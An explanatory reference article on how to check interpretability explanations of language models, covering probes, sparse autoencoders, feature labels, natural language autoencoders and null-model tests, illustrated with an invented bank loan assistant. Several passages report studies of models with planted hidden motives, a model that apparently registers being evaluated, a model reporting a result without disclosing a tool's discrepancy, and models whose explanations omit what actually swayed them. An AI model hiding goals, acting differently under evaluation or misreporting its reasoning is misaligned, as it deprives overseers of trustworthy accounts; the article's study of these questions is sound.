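# How to Verify Interpretability-Based Explanations of AI Models: What Counts as Checked Evidence

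## What an interpretability explanation claims, and what checking it means

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies what happens inside a model between its input and its output. Today it usually studies large language models, which are neural networks that take in text and produce more text. An interpretability explanation links some behaviour of the model, such as refusing a request, to something inside it. Most explanations are mechanistic, meaning they name parts of the model and describe what those parts do. A smaller group, called topological explanations, explains behaviour by the shape or connectivity of the model's data, weights or activations.

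### Why the parameters do not explain the behaviour

A neural network is a long series of arithmetic operations. Text goes in as lists of numbers, each layer transforms those numbers for the next, and the last layer produces a probability for each possible next word. Most of the arithmetic uses the model's parameters, which are numbers that stay fixed once training ends. The numbers that pass through the network on a particular input are called activations. Someone who has all the parameters can repeat the whole calculation exactly and still not know why the model refused one customer and not another.

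Part of the reason is that training sets a model's parameters without assigning a meaning to any of them. It repeatedly adjusts them so that the model predicts its training text better. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) points out that developers design only the training process and, in almost all cases, do not understand the mechanisms it produces.

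Training can produce a network that solves a problem in an unexpected way. Sharkey and colleagues describe a small network that learned modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces, where 9 plus 5 makes 2. A person would add and carry, but the network used a method built on Fourier transforms, which rewrite numbers as waves. Researchers worked this out only afterwards. Both methods give the same sums, so correct answers alone could not have shown which one the network used.

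The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that general-purpose models have billions or trillions of parameters and spread information across many neurons, which makes it hard to isolate the part responsible for a behaviour. A single neuron also often responds to several unrelated concepts. One popular account, the superposition hypothesis, is that a model represents more concepts than its activations have dimensions, so concepts must share neurons. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), treats this as a hypothesis, not an established fact. Researchers have therefore looked for better units than the neuron. According to the *International AI Safety Report*, the tools they use need major simplifying assumptions and can mislead when misused.

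### The basic tools

A feature is a direction or pattern in the activations that researchers take to represent a concept, such as the colour red or words of praise. Some papers define the term more strictly than others. Barez and colleagues call something a feature only if it predicts the concept and causally affects it. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, use the word for any subspace of the activations and leave experiments to determine what that subspace represents. A reviewer who sees the word in a supplier's document should find out which definition the writer is using.

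A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to detect one chosen concept from a model's activations. They run labelled sentences through the model, record the activations, and fit the classifier, often a logistic regression, to predict the labels.

A sparse autoencoder is a second network, trained without labels, that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. Its standard training penalises the error in the rebuilt activation and the total strength of the features in use, but does not reward features for making sense to people. Šekrst and Geld (2026) stress in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that features get their names later, when a person or another model looks at the texts on which a feature is most active and writes down what they have in common.

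A circuit is a subset of a model's components, and the connections between them, that researchers believe produce a given behaviour. One well-known circuit continues repeated sequences: after A B C A B, the model predicts C. In a small two-layer model, one attention head (a component that moves information between words) copies each word's identity to the position after it. A second head uses that copy to find the word that followed the earlier B.

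The remaining tools change the model while it runs. In ablation, researchers disable a component, for instance by fixing its output at zero or at its average, and see what changes. In activation patching, they copy an activation from one run into another, say from a run where the model refused a prompt into one where it answered, and measure how much the output changes.

### Plausible, faithful and checked

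An explanation can persuade everyone who reads it and still be wrong about the model. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish plausible explanations, which convince people, from faithful ones, which accurately reflect how the model reached its output. They imagine a system that explains each answer by highlighting parts of the input. It highlights random content words when the answer is right and random punctuation marks when the answer is wrong. People would make better decisions with this system because they could use the nicer-looking highlights to recognize answers they should trust, even though the highlights would reveal nothing about how the model worked.

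Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human judgement of an explanation measures only its plausibility, because a person who could see that the explanation was faithful would already understand the model and not need it. They worry most about a judge who receives a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, assumes the attached explanation is the model's real reasoning, and acts on it.

Faithfulness is a matter of degree. Every explanation simplifies, so on some inputs it will differ from what the model does. Jacovi and Goldberg ask researchers to state how faithful a method is for particular models, tasks or kinds of input. The gap can be wide for circuits, which typically explain 60 to 80 per cent of a behaviour's variance, according to Barez and colleagues.

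A reviewer cannot tell whether an explanation is faithful just by reading it, but can find out how it was tested. This reference calls a claim "checked" if someone ran a test that could have refuted it, the claim passed, and someone else can rerun the test. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) sets a similar standard, requiring interpretability claims to be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. A checked claim is not necessarily true, since it may fail a harder test later, and a faithful explanation that nobody has tested is still unchecked.

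Šekrst and Geld describe a test of the right kind, which researchers at Anthropic ran on the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers asked the model for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. It answered Austin, and their map of its features showed a Texas feature becoming active as an intermediate step. To test whether the model relied on that step, they suppressed the Texas feature and put a California feature in its place, and the model answered Sacramento. If it had still answered Austin, the result would have counted against the explanation. Šekrst and Geld point out that a gap remains, because the features belonged to a substitute network that the researchers had trained to imitate the original model, although the changed answer came from the original.

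### Four strengths of claim

Suppose a team studies why a model refuses some requests. What it says about a feature can be descriptive, predictive, causal or mechanistic.

| Strength | The claim | Evidence that supports it | What this evidence leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptive | These activations contain enough information to tell refusals from answers | A probe separates the two on labelled prompts | Whether the model uses the information |
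| Predictive | The feature forecasts refusals on new prompts | The forecast holds on prompts that nobody used to find the feature | Whether the feature, or something that accompanies it, produces the refusal |
| Causal | Changing the feature changes how often the model refuses | Ablation or patching shifts the refusal rate | Whether the model normally refuses by this route, and what happens on other prompts |
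| Mechanistic | This part performs this step in producing a refusal | Tests that the step fails without the part and that no other part does the same work | Inputs and model versions outside the tests |

Joshi and colleagues apply the computer scientist Judea Pearl's ladder of causation to the refusal example. Its rungs are association, intervention and counterfactual. A counterfactual is what would have happened in the same case had one thing been different. Evidence from one rung does not support a claim on the next. Descriptive and predictive claims belong on the first rung, and causal claims on the second. Mechanistic claims belong on the third, and usually also imply that no other part of the model performs the same function.

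The text that activates a feature can be a poor guide to what the feature causes the model to do. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, sampled 100 sparse autoencoder features from every layer of two sizes of Google's Gemma 2 model. They gave each feature an input score, which is high when the words that activate it match the words it points to, and an output score, which is high when turning it up makes the model more likely to produce those words. Features rarely scored high on both. One feature responded strongly to the word "primary", with an input score of 0.82, but its output score was nearly zero, and when the researchers pushed it hard, the model just repeated "school". A feature for "hair" scored zero on input and 0.81 on output, and at the right setting it produced fluent text about a girl's hair. Judging these features by their activating text would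 credit the first with an influence it lacks and overlook the second. A causal claim therefore requires intervening on the feature and measuring the change, as *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) states.

A feature can predict a model's behaviour accurately without causing it. Joshi and colleagues note that an earlier layer may encode some other concept that affects both the activations and the refusal. A probe would then predict refusals very well, but editing what it reads might do nothing. Barez and colleagues describe simple probes that detected a hidden behaviour researchers had trained into a model, scoring over 99 per cent on a standard measure of how well a detector separates two groups. That is enough for an alarm, but claiming that the feature causes the behaviour, or that editing the feature would remove it, requires further evidence.

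A successful intervention shows that researchers have found a way to change the model's behaviour, but the model may ordinarily produce that behaviour through another mechanism, or through several at once. Conversely, a part may matter even if ablating it changes nothing, because a redundant path can take over. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, sum up the problem as "Validation is not identification", meaning that a good test score supports a causal interpretation only under further conditions, which authors seldom state.

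Joshi and colleagues annotated 186 claims from 50 papers and found that roughly half could be read as claiming more than their evidence supports. They inferred the strength of each claim from verbs such as "encodes" and "mediates", which some researchers use loosely, so the figure counts possible overstatements. They attribute this to the field's unsettled vocabulary rather than to unreliable findings. Readers outside the field are still likely to take the stronger reading, because they have only the verb to judge by.

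Joshi and colleagues argue that an interpretability method's success on test tasks carries over to other cases only if the method has found something that matters beyond the test. They cite model edits that stop working when a user rephrases the question, and probes that fail when the data change. Some researchers think a method that works needs no further justification. Joshi and colleagues are responding to the best-known version of this view, from Neel Nanda and colleagues, who would judge interpretability by its success on well-chosen test tasks. The response is especially relevant to an organisation that must answer for a model's behaviour on inputs the organisation has not yet seen.

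### An invented example: the loan assistant

Take a fictional bank that uses a language model to read loan applications, with the letters that accompany them, and to recommend approval or refusal. The supplier tells the bank that a feature inside the assistant represents "financial distress" and drives refusals. It encloses a page of texts on which the feature is most active, full of missed payments and pleas for more time. Most people would find the page convincing. The claim holds only if every one of these links holds:

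1. The method worked. The sparse autoencoder has to rebuild the assistant's activations so closely that the assistant behaves the same when the rebuilt versions replace the originals. In a poorly tuned dictionary, Barez and colleagues report, up to half the features may be dead, meaning that they almost never become active.
2. The feature exists in the model and is no by-product of one particular dictionary. Lin and Liu cite experiments in which about a third of the features in a larger sparse autoencoder were missing from a smaller one for the same model.
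3. The label fits. Lee and colleagues imagine a translation model whose training data contain only male doctors and no other men. A neuron that brings about the masculine form fits the labels "doctor" and "male" equally well, until someone tries sentences in which the two come apart. "Financial distress" may likewise fit the supplier's page no better than "mentions a missed payment" or "writes anxiously".
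4. The feature causes refusals. Somebody has to change it inside the assistant and show that the recommendations change.
5. All of this holds for the deployed model and its real inputs. Lee and colleagues recount how a refusal feature that researchers had found on chat-formatted text failed to carry over to ordinary web text. The bank may run a later version of the model, and its applicants do not write like the supplier's test prompts.

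Doubts about the links compound, so a reviewer who is 90 per cent sure of each of the five links, and treats them as independent, should be about 59 per cent sure of the whole explanation. The verb "drives" also needs a definition, because it could mean that the feature raises the refusal rate or that the feature is part of how the assistant comes to refuse.

How much of this a team needs to check depends on what it has to decide. The bank's technical team has to decide whether to monitor the feature or to turn it down when the assistant refuses too many people. Monitoring needs only a predictive claim, but turning the feature down needs a causal one. Model validation, the unit that tests models independently of the people who build or buy them, decides whether the assistant may go into use and within what limits, so it has to check all five links.

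The bank's compliance team has the harder task of deciding whether the bank can truthfully give "financial distress" as the reason for a refusal, and whether the feature is a proxy for something the bank must not consider. To answer the first question, the team needs to know whether a particular applicant would have got the loan if the feature had been inactive. An average effect over thousands of applications does not show this, and Joshi and colleagues regard such single-case counterfactuals as largely unverifiable without controlled supervision.

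Internal audit, which has its own evidence standards, decides whether the validation team ran the tests on record and whether the results justified the approval, without redoing the science. The outside assessor decides whether to endorse a conclusion that a supervisor or the public may rely on, perhaps with far less access to the model than the supplier had. Barez and colleagues want regulators to separate automated hypotheses from findings that have passed human or causal checks, and the supplier's page of examples is still a hypothesis. Šekrst and Geld, writing about a newer method that turns activations into English sentences, warn that a regulator who believes it reveals a model's "true thoughts" will treat an explanation as testimony and take the absence of one to mean the model is in the clear.

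## Explanations judged by how convincing they read

Example texts, like the page the supplier sent to the bank, are the most common kind of evidence for an interpretability claim. Someone compares an explanation with a few examples and decides that it fits. Dictionaries of features are now so large that another language model often makes the comparison.

### How a feature gets its label

To label a feature of a sparse autoencoder, researchers run a large body of text through the model and record how strongly the feature activates on each token (a word or part of a word). A person or a language model then writes the label based on the passages where the feature activates most strongly. Šekrst and Geld trace automated labeling to OpenAI researchers, who used it on GPT-2's neurons in 2023.

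A second step scores the label. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) describes a set-up in which GPT-4o-mini writes a label from up to ten of the passages that activate the feature most strongly. In a separate call, the same model is given the label and ten shuffled texts, five that activate the feature and five chosen at random, and must pick out the activating ones. The label's score is the model's accuracy on this task, where guessing would score about 50 per cent.

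A bad label can fail this test, but the test is easy to pass because random texts differ from the activating ones in many ways, and a label that matches any of those differences will score well. If the bank's feature actually responds to anxious writing, the label "financial distress" would still separate worried loan letters from random web pages. Šekrst and Geld note that the OpenAI researchers acknowledged that the score can't be used to distinguish a label that captures what a neuron does from one that captures something correlated with it.

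Other scoring methods catch different mistakes in a label. *Circuit Insights* (2025) lists four approaches, in which a model predicts the feature's activations from the label, judges whether texts match the label, writes new texts from it, or measures the feature's effect on the output. Only the last gives evidence about what the feature causes. The third penalises labels that are too broad. If a feature responds only to missed payments but is labelled "money", many of the texts a model writes from the label will leave the feature inactive, so the label scores badly. *Semantic Regexes* (2025) explains that matching known examples has the opposite bias and penalises labels that are too narrow.

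*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) makes the matching test harder. The labelling model sees weak activations as well as strong ones, the test uses separate articles, and some wrong options are texts that activate a similar feature but not this one. Two models from different developers write the labels, and each tests the other's. *SAEExplainer* (2026) gave people a comparable task. Three annotators used each label to choose between a text that activated the feature and one of similar meaning that did not. With labels from the best method, they chose correctly for an average of 43.67 out of 50 features, compared with 25 expected from guessing. Good labels therefore carry information about when a feature activates.

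Reviewers can still miss faults that no single label reveals. In *DECODE* (2026), one feature responded to words beginning with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", and another responded only to "state". Both labels were accurate, and a reviewer had to compare the two features to see that the dictionary had split the words by an arbitrary rule. Another reviewer read the machine-written explanations before the examples, and the explanations anchored their judgement. Scores made little difference to anyone's decisions.

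### Labels that fit every example and are wrong

More examples of the same kind do not solve the problem. In the thought experiment by Lee and colleagues, the labels "doctor" and "male" are equally good fits for the neuron that makes a translation masculine, and they would remain so after a million more sentences from the same source.

Which label is correct matters because, if the neuron responds to doctors, the model is inferring gender from profession, which may be a bias that needs fixing. A neuron that responds to males only represents the gender of the person in the sentence.

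*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) recounts a similar case in a real network. In 2021, Bolukbasi and colleagues studied BERT, an early language model from Google. They took single coordinates of BERT's final-layer activations and collected the sentences that produced the highest values in each of four bodies of text. For one coordinate, three of these collections each supported a confident description, but the three descriptions were incompatible.

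They then repeated the exercise with random directions. Annotators found a pattern in 82 per cent of the sentence sets for these directions, against 80 per cent for BERT's own coordinates and 14 per cent for sentences picked at random. The samples were small, at 25 to 33 items each, but the comparison casts serious doubt on this way of judging explanations. Sentences that lie far out in any one direction tend to resemble each other, and people are good at noticing the resemblance, so a pattern among the top examples is no evidence that the direction represents anything in the model. Automated scores have the same weakness when they depend only slightly on what the dictionary has learned.

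### Whether explanations help people catch errors

In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) tested whether readable explanations of AI answers improve people's judgement of those answers on balance. They recruited high-school graduates who knew some science but could not solve the problems, which came from a hard Indian engineering entrance exam. Each person judged eight AI answers, half of them wrong, and earned a bonus for every correct judgement. Each of five groups of 25 saw different material alongside the answers.

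| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Judgements correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% | 54% |
| Summary of the model's reasoning | 65% | 52% | 56% |
| The model's full reasoning text | 76% | 55% | 60% |
| An argument for the answer | 75% | 58% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% | 60% |

The column for wrong answers is calculated from the precision and recall that Palod and colleagues report. Their numbers don't fully support their conclusion that one-sided explanations persuade without informing. An argument for the answer made people accept more wrong answers, but it increased their acceptance of right answers by more. Of the answers accepted by the group that saw no explanation, 47 per cent were wrong, the highest share of any group. People accepted wrong answers least often when they saw arguments on both sides, although with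 groups this small, a gap of six points could be due to chance.

Another experiment found a large benefit from explanations. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people answered questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, with an AI's help. Those who saw only the AI's prediction got 48.5 per cent right, and those who also saw an explanation written by a language model got 72.5 per cent. The group that saw explanations corrected 47.5 per cent of the AI's errors, the best rate of any group.

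The most likely reason for the difference is that an LSAT question contains what a reader needs to check an argument, whereas Palod and colleagues chose people who could not check. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) cites earlier work for a similar argument, that explanations seldom improve the joint decisions of people and AI because they do not help people verify the answer. A compliance officer reading about a feature inside a model is more like the exam candidates who could not check.

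Few studies have tested explanations based on features. Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, looked for changes in a model as it trained on Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation. They generated hypotheses about its behaviour, some from sparse autoencoder features and some from language models' summaries of the games. Three experts, who didn't know where each hypothesis came from, rated those from summaries highly. Language models then tried to identify which of two game excerpts came from earlier in training, with and without a hypothesis. Only 3 of the 14 summary hypotheses significantly improved the answers, compared with 9 of 20 from single features and 26 of 29 from groups of related features.

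In a further test with people, Yan and colleagues found that even interesting and seemingly helpful features could be "worse than useless". Their autoencoder belonged to a different model, which only read the game records, so the hypotheses were about the text of the games, not the player's internal workings. The same test can be used for both kinds of claim. Barez and colleagues recommend a similar protocol: show people an explanation, have them predict the model's behaviour on new inputs, and compare their accuracy with that of people who saw no explanation.

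### Natural language autoencoders

A newer method produces paragraphs rather than labels of a few words, which makes the problem of plausibility harder. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) introduced it at Anthropic in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. A natural language autoencoder, or NLA, consists of two adapted copies of the model under study. The first, the verbaliser, writes a short text from a single activation. The second, the reconstructor, estimates the activation from that text alone.

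Training starts from summaries. Claude summarises many passages, and the verbaliser learns to produce such a summary from the activation at the end of each passage, while the reconstructor learns the reverse. Afterwards the two train together, and the verbaliser earns a reward when the reconstructor comes close to the original. A penalty for drifting too far from the initial writing style keeps the text readable. The researchers measure success as the fraction of variance explained:

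FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here h is the original activation, ĥ is the rebuilt one, and h̄ is the average activation. The score is 1 for a perfect rebuild and 0 for always guessing the average. The NLAs for three Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8. The score does not measure whether the text is true.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore looked for other evidence. On five tasks with known answers, a grader who read only the NLA's text did better as training went on, although some gains were small. The researchers also tried to change the model's output by editing the text. When Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet about a man who grabbed a carrot, the NLA's text mentioned "rabbit" before the model had begun the rhyming line. The researchers changed the rabbit words to mouse words, turned both versions of the text back into activations, and added the difference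 to the model's own activations. About half the time, the line then ended in a word other than "rabbit", usually "mouse" or "house".

Another test was an auditing game, in which an AI agent had to find the hidden motive that researchers had trained into a model. Anthropic's public announcement, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), reports that agents with an NLA found the motive 12 to 15 per cent of the time without seeing the training data, while agents without one found it less than 3 per cent of the time. The announcement describes the method as turning Claude's "thoughts" into text, and it also warns that the explanations can be wrong.

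In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) checked four NLAs that Anthropic had released for other developers' models. Between 76 and 93 per cent of the explanations' assertions contradicted the model's input text or had no support in it. Yet a judge given only the explanation could pick the true continuation of that text from ten candidates at least 96 per cent of the time. For a sentence about a performer called Jonn Hart, one NLA invented several different real names for him, but a reader would still have learned that the passage concerned a stage name.

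Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training, but when Lek and colleagues retrained NLAs on three open models, unsupported claims and writing defects increased as reconstruction improved. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) reduced false claims by rewarding accuracy in a short final phase, but the text became vague when they applied the reward throughout training. Their paper also has the best evidence that NLA text can add something, since a small model judged the native language of an essay's writer more accurately from NLA descriptions of its own activations than from the essay.

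### Identifying an activation without explaining it

In October 2026, Šekrst and Geld argued that better reconstruction would not fix the underlying problem. For example, an explanation might describe an activation as responding to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and as the model deciding to soften bad news. The reconstructor may need only the part about the words, which identifies the activation. The part about softening bad news is a claim about what the activation does. If someone replaced that claim with a false one, such as that the model is estimating the reader's social class, the score would change only as far as the new wording changed the rebuilt activation. The score cannot refute claims about what the activation does, because the reconstructor has no access to that information.

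Šekrst and Geld accept that editing the text changes the model's behaviour, as with the rabbit and the mouse, but they credit the intervention, not the reconstruction score. They also think that an intervention can leave open which description is correct. In one of Anthropic's tests, NLA text suggested that Claude suspected it was being evaluated, and such mentions became rarer when researchers made the prompts more realistic. This supports the existence of some state that tracks the difference. That state could be a belief about being tested, but a state that registers artificial prompts or the format of a benchmark would respond in the same way.

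Fraser-Taliente and colleagues themselves advise readers to look for recurring themes and confirm them by other methods. Šekrst and Geld's sharpest objection is that this advice works for ordinary behaviour, where other methods exist, but auditors most want to use NLAs to detect concealed aims. They argue that for a production model, auditors have no known answer to check the explanations against.

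Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested a related argument on one released NLA. Each explanation was scored by how close the activation the reconstructor rebuilt from it came to the original activation. The right explanation scored higher than explanations of other activations in all 320 comparisons. When the rival was the same explanation with one claim changed to something false, the unaltered version scored higher only 60.2 per cent of the time (standard error 6.7 points, chance 50 per cent).

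The result fits the argument, but it is weaker than it looks because it comes from 35 cases and Denamganaï had to assume that the NLA's own explanation was true. Given the error rates that Lek and colleagues found, the original claim must often have been false as well, so the judge would have had no true claim to prefer.

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), whose team included some of the NLA's developers, provide better evidence in *Would this change your answer?*. They collected examples of odd model behaviour from ordinary use and found causes by editing the prompts. For example, Google's Gemma 3 misdescribed the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 attempts, but in only 1 of 30 after the researchers renamed the parameters "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". Another AI then tried to predict which edits would change a model's behaviour. It did no better with NLAs, sparse autoencoder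 features or a third activation-reading tool than with the conversation alone. The NLA text usually mentioned both the relevant concept and the behaviour, but described one as causing the other for only 0.6 per cent of the edits that changed the behaviour.

Karvonen and colleagues note that the same kinds of tool had helped in auditing games, where researchers had planted the behaviour. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that, for naturally occurring behaviour, the activations may contain little information about what would have happened otherwise.

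### Models' accounts of themselves

The easiest way to get an explanation is to ask the model why it gave an answer. Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, tested such explanations against a cause he controlled. He gave small open models 2,116 multiple-choice questions, with and without a sentence saying that a domain expert had chosen a particular wrong option. In three models, the sentence raised the rate of choosing that option by 64 to 68 percentage points. When the models then explained their choice, they attributed it to the expert in 0.4, 1.8 and 6.4 per cent of cases.

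These explanations fail badly as reports of what influenced the answer. They do not show whether the model used the expert's opinion to produce the explanation but left it unmentioned. To find out, Eftekharizadeh examined the models' activations with three methods. Each method had a control that used the same procedure but removed the information about which option the expert had named.

- He looked for a small set of components that carried the expert's influence into the explanation. The best set had 1.85 times the effect of a comparable random set, short of the factor of 2 that he had fixed beforehand.
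- He patched activations from the answering stage into the explaining stage, which shifted the model's next-word probabilities by 0.194 on his scale. Activations from a run in which the expert had named a different option shifted them by 0.189, so the effect hardly depended on what the expert had said.
- He fitted directions in the activations that encoded which option the expert had named. They captured 94 to 97 per cent of the variation, but encoding a fact is not the same as using it. Erasing the direction in Llama-3.2-3B had the largest effect in the study, and that was only 0.28 per cent of the effect of actually changing the expert's opinion.

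The Llama result would have passed a common check, because the direction had a larger effect than a random direction of similar geometry. Eftekharizadeh also fitted a direction by the same procedure after scrambling the labels, so that it contained no information about the expert's choice. This scrambled-label direction reproduced 61 to 76 per cent of the effect. His rule required that share to be reliably below half, so the result failed.

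A fourth model, Llama-3.2-1B, passed under one of the two interventions. In that intervention, the edit to the real direction was roughly three to twelve times as large as the edits to the controls, which may explain the real direction's advantage. Eftekharizadeh concludes that the models' use of the expert's opinion in their explanations is "not established". They may still use it through a route he did not test.

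### What a convincing explanation is good for

A plausible explanation can tell researchers where to look for evidence. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, and the NLA's text referred to Russian well before the answer began. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues guessed that someone had translated prompts in the training data but left the replies in the original language, then searched the data and found such pairs. In another case, a rigged tool returned 492 for a sum whose answer was 491, and the model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The NLA's text suggested that the model had worked out the answer beforehand, and a separate map of the model's features supported this. Both explanations were guesses until evidence from outside the NLA supported them.

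Readable wording is also useful after testing, because a risk committee cannot discuss feature 10361 by its number. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) treats its feature labels as brief aids to the reader, not definitive names. Šekrst and Geld would go further and record what identifies a state separately from what it supposedly does, marking the supposed effect as a hypothesis until it has passed an intervention test. In the bank's records, "financial distress" could then be the feature's working name, while "drives refusals" would remain a hypothesis until someone had changed the feature and counted the refusals.

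## Control tests on networks where the answer is known

Before relying on an interpretability method, researchers can test it on networks where they know the answer. They can run it on a network with nothing to find, to see how readily it gives false positives, or on one in which they have planted a mechanism, to see whether it finds that mechanism. Neither test proves anything about the "financial distress" feature in the bank's loan assistant, but if the supplier's method fails them, the bank has little reason to trust its results.

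### A dead salmon and a random network

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis of the time found spots in the salmon's brain whose activity predicted the emotional content of the photographs. The analysis had tested many spots one by one without correcting for the number of tests, so some seemed predictive by chance.

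*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) repeats the exercise with BERT. The researchers gave the network random parameters, so it had learned nothing, and ran 300 sentences from film reviews through it. They still found activation patterns in several layers that correlated with whether a review was positive, at the usual 5 per cent significance threshold. A probe trained on the same activations also predicted sentiment better than guessing.

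The correlations are false positives from running many tests, as in the dead salmon study, and the standard correction for multiple tests would remove them. The probe's result is harder to deal with because its accuracy is real. A random network still turns each word into its own list of numbers, and the average over a sentence retains some information about which words it contained. A probe can therefore learn to associate "awful" with bad reviews. That association comes from the film reviews, but a careless reader would take it for something BERT had learned.

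Researchers studying image classifiers met the same problem earlier. Saliency maps highlight the pixels that supposedly mattered most to a classifier's decision. In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues randomised classifiers' weights and showed that such maps can still look plausible.

### How a null test works

A null test compares the real network with networks that lack the mechanism, which is a much harder standard to beat than guessing. It has four steps:

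1. Choose a score for how well the explanation fits, such as the accuracy of a probe.
2. Choose a null, meaning a way to remove the mechanism while leaving as much else as possible unchanged.
3. Make B null versions and rerun the whole analysis on each.
4. Count how many null versions score at least as high as the real network.

The p-value follows from the count:

p = (1 + number of null versions that score at least as high) / (B + 1)

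The added 1 counts the real network. If the real network were no different from the null versions, it would be equally likely to take any place in a ranking of all B + 1 networks, so its chance of ranking first would be 1/(B + 1). With 20 null versions, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048, which is just under the 5 per cent threshold. If one null version does as well as the real network, the p-value rises to 2/21, or about 0.095, and the claim fails. With 100 null versions, the smallest possible p-value is about 0.0099.

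The "whole analysis" in step 3 includes every choice the researchers made. Suppose they tested 12 layers and reported the best. Twelve independent tests at the 5 per cent threshold have a 46 per cent chance of producing at least one false alarm. Dividing the threshold by 12 would fix this, but a p-value that low requires at least 239 null versions. Researchers need fewer null versions if they also pick the best layer in each one and compare the reported result with those. The same applies to a supplier who searched tens of thousands of features for the one that best matches refusals.

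*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* applies the test to three well-known kinds of probe, each with 100 null versions. The sentiment probes, trained on 1,000 sentences, beat guessing by a wide margin at every layer of the trained BERT, but at no layer did the test distinguish them from probes on randomised copies. Their accuracy is therefore not evidence that BERT represents sentiment. The result doesn't rule this out, and BERT's advantage over the randomised copies grew towards the later layers. Probes for parts of speech did outperform those on randomised copies, but only in the middle layers, and by much less than a comparison with guessing had suggested.

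The third experiment used the names of places. A probe tried to predict latitude and longitude from the activations of Pythia-160m, a small open language model. The null versions kept the model's embeddings (the lists of numbers that stand for words before the first layer) and randomised everything after them. The probe could explain about 45 per cent of the variation in location from the embeddings alone. Random layers reduced this to about 38 per cent, while the trained layers raised it slightly, so the probe did clearly better on the trained model than on the null versions by the last layers. The later layers had therefore learned some geography, but most of what the probe read was already in the embeddings, where training had put it. The claim that the model contains a map holds up far better under this test than the claim that the later layers build one.

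Each null rules out a different rival explanation, so a p-value means little unless the researchers name the null they used.

| Null | What the researchers change | What a clear win for the real network rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | They reassign the labels at random | The method is flexible enough to fit any labels |
| Random rotation | They turn the activations at one layer to new axes | Any set of axes would have looked as meaningful |
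| One random block | They randomise the parameters of one block of layers | The result does not depend on what that block learned |
| Random layers, real embeddings | They randomise everything after the embeddings | The information was already in the embeddings |
| Fully random network | They randomise every parameter | The input text and the network's architecture are enough to produce the result |
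| Early checkpoint | They use a copy saved partway through training | The result was there before training had finished |

A null control can also be useless for a particular method. For example, an ordinary linear probe does equally well on rotated activations because it can learn the rotated direction. In Eftekharizadeh's study of the expert's opinion, random directions were too easy a control, and only directions fitted to scrambled labels revealed the problem with the result.

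Shuffling labels, rotating activations and randomising one block require at most a single run of the model and no retraining. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) includes such controls in its proposed guidelines for auditors, who should see the result get worse when the method runs on a null. Beating the null is still a low bar, because several incompatible explanations of the same network may all do so, and choosing between them is a separate problem.

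### Sparse autoencoders against random baselines

Sparse autoencoders are an obvious candidate for a null test, because the usual evidence for them is that their features are easy to label. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* reports such a test, in which autoencoders were trained on Pythia models of many sizes, randomised in several ways. The labels and rebuilt activations often scored about as well as those from trained models. As with the film reviews, the text alone contains patterns that an autoencoder can find. A feature of a random network may respond reliably to sentences about money and be labelled accurately, even though the network has learned nothing about money.

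Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, left the language model intact and randomised parts of the autoencoder. An autoencoder has an encoder, which determines how active each feature is on a given text, and a decoder, which holds one direction per feature. The researchers trained a normal autoencoder and three restricted versions. The first kept the decoder's random starting directions fixed, the second let them move only slightly, and the third kept a random encoder and learned only the decoder and the thresholds at which features become active.

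The researchers compared the versions on four measures. The first two were the variance explained and the label score. The third was a probing test of how well the single best feature identifies a concept such as sentiment, where guessing scores 0.5. The fourth was a causal editing test, in which they swapped feature values so that the model placed Paris in Japan, then checked that it still gave French as the language Parisians speak.

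The restricted versions scored nearly as well as full training on labels (0.87 against 0.90) and probing (0.69 against 0.72), and slightly better on causal editing (0.73 against 0.72). But these figures are for the best restricted version on each measure, and no single version did that well on all of them. The table gives results for one popular design, BatchTopK, on a middle layer of Gemma 2.

| Version | Variance explained | Probing | Causal editing |
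|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Decoder almost fixed | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Decoder fixed at random | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Encoder fixed at random | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

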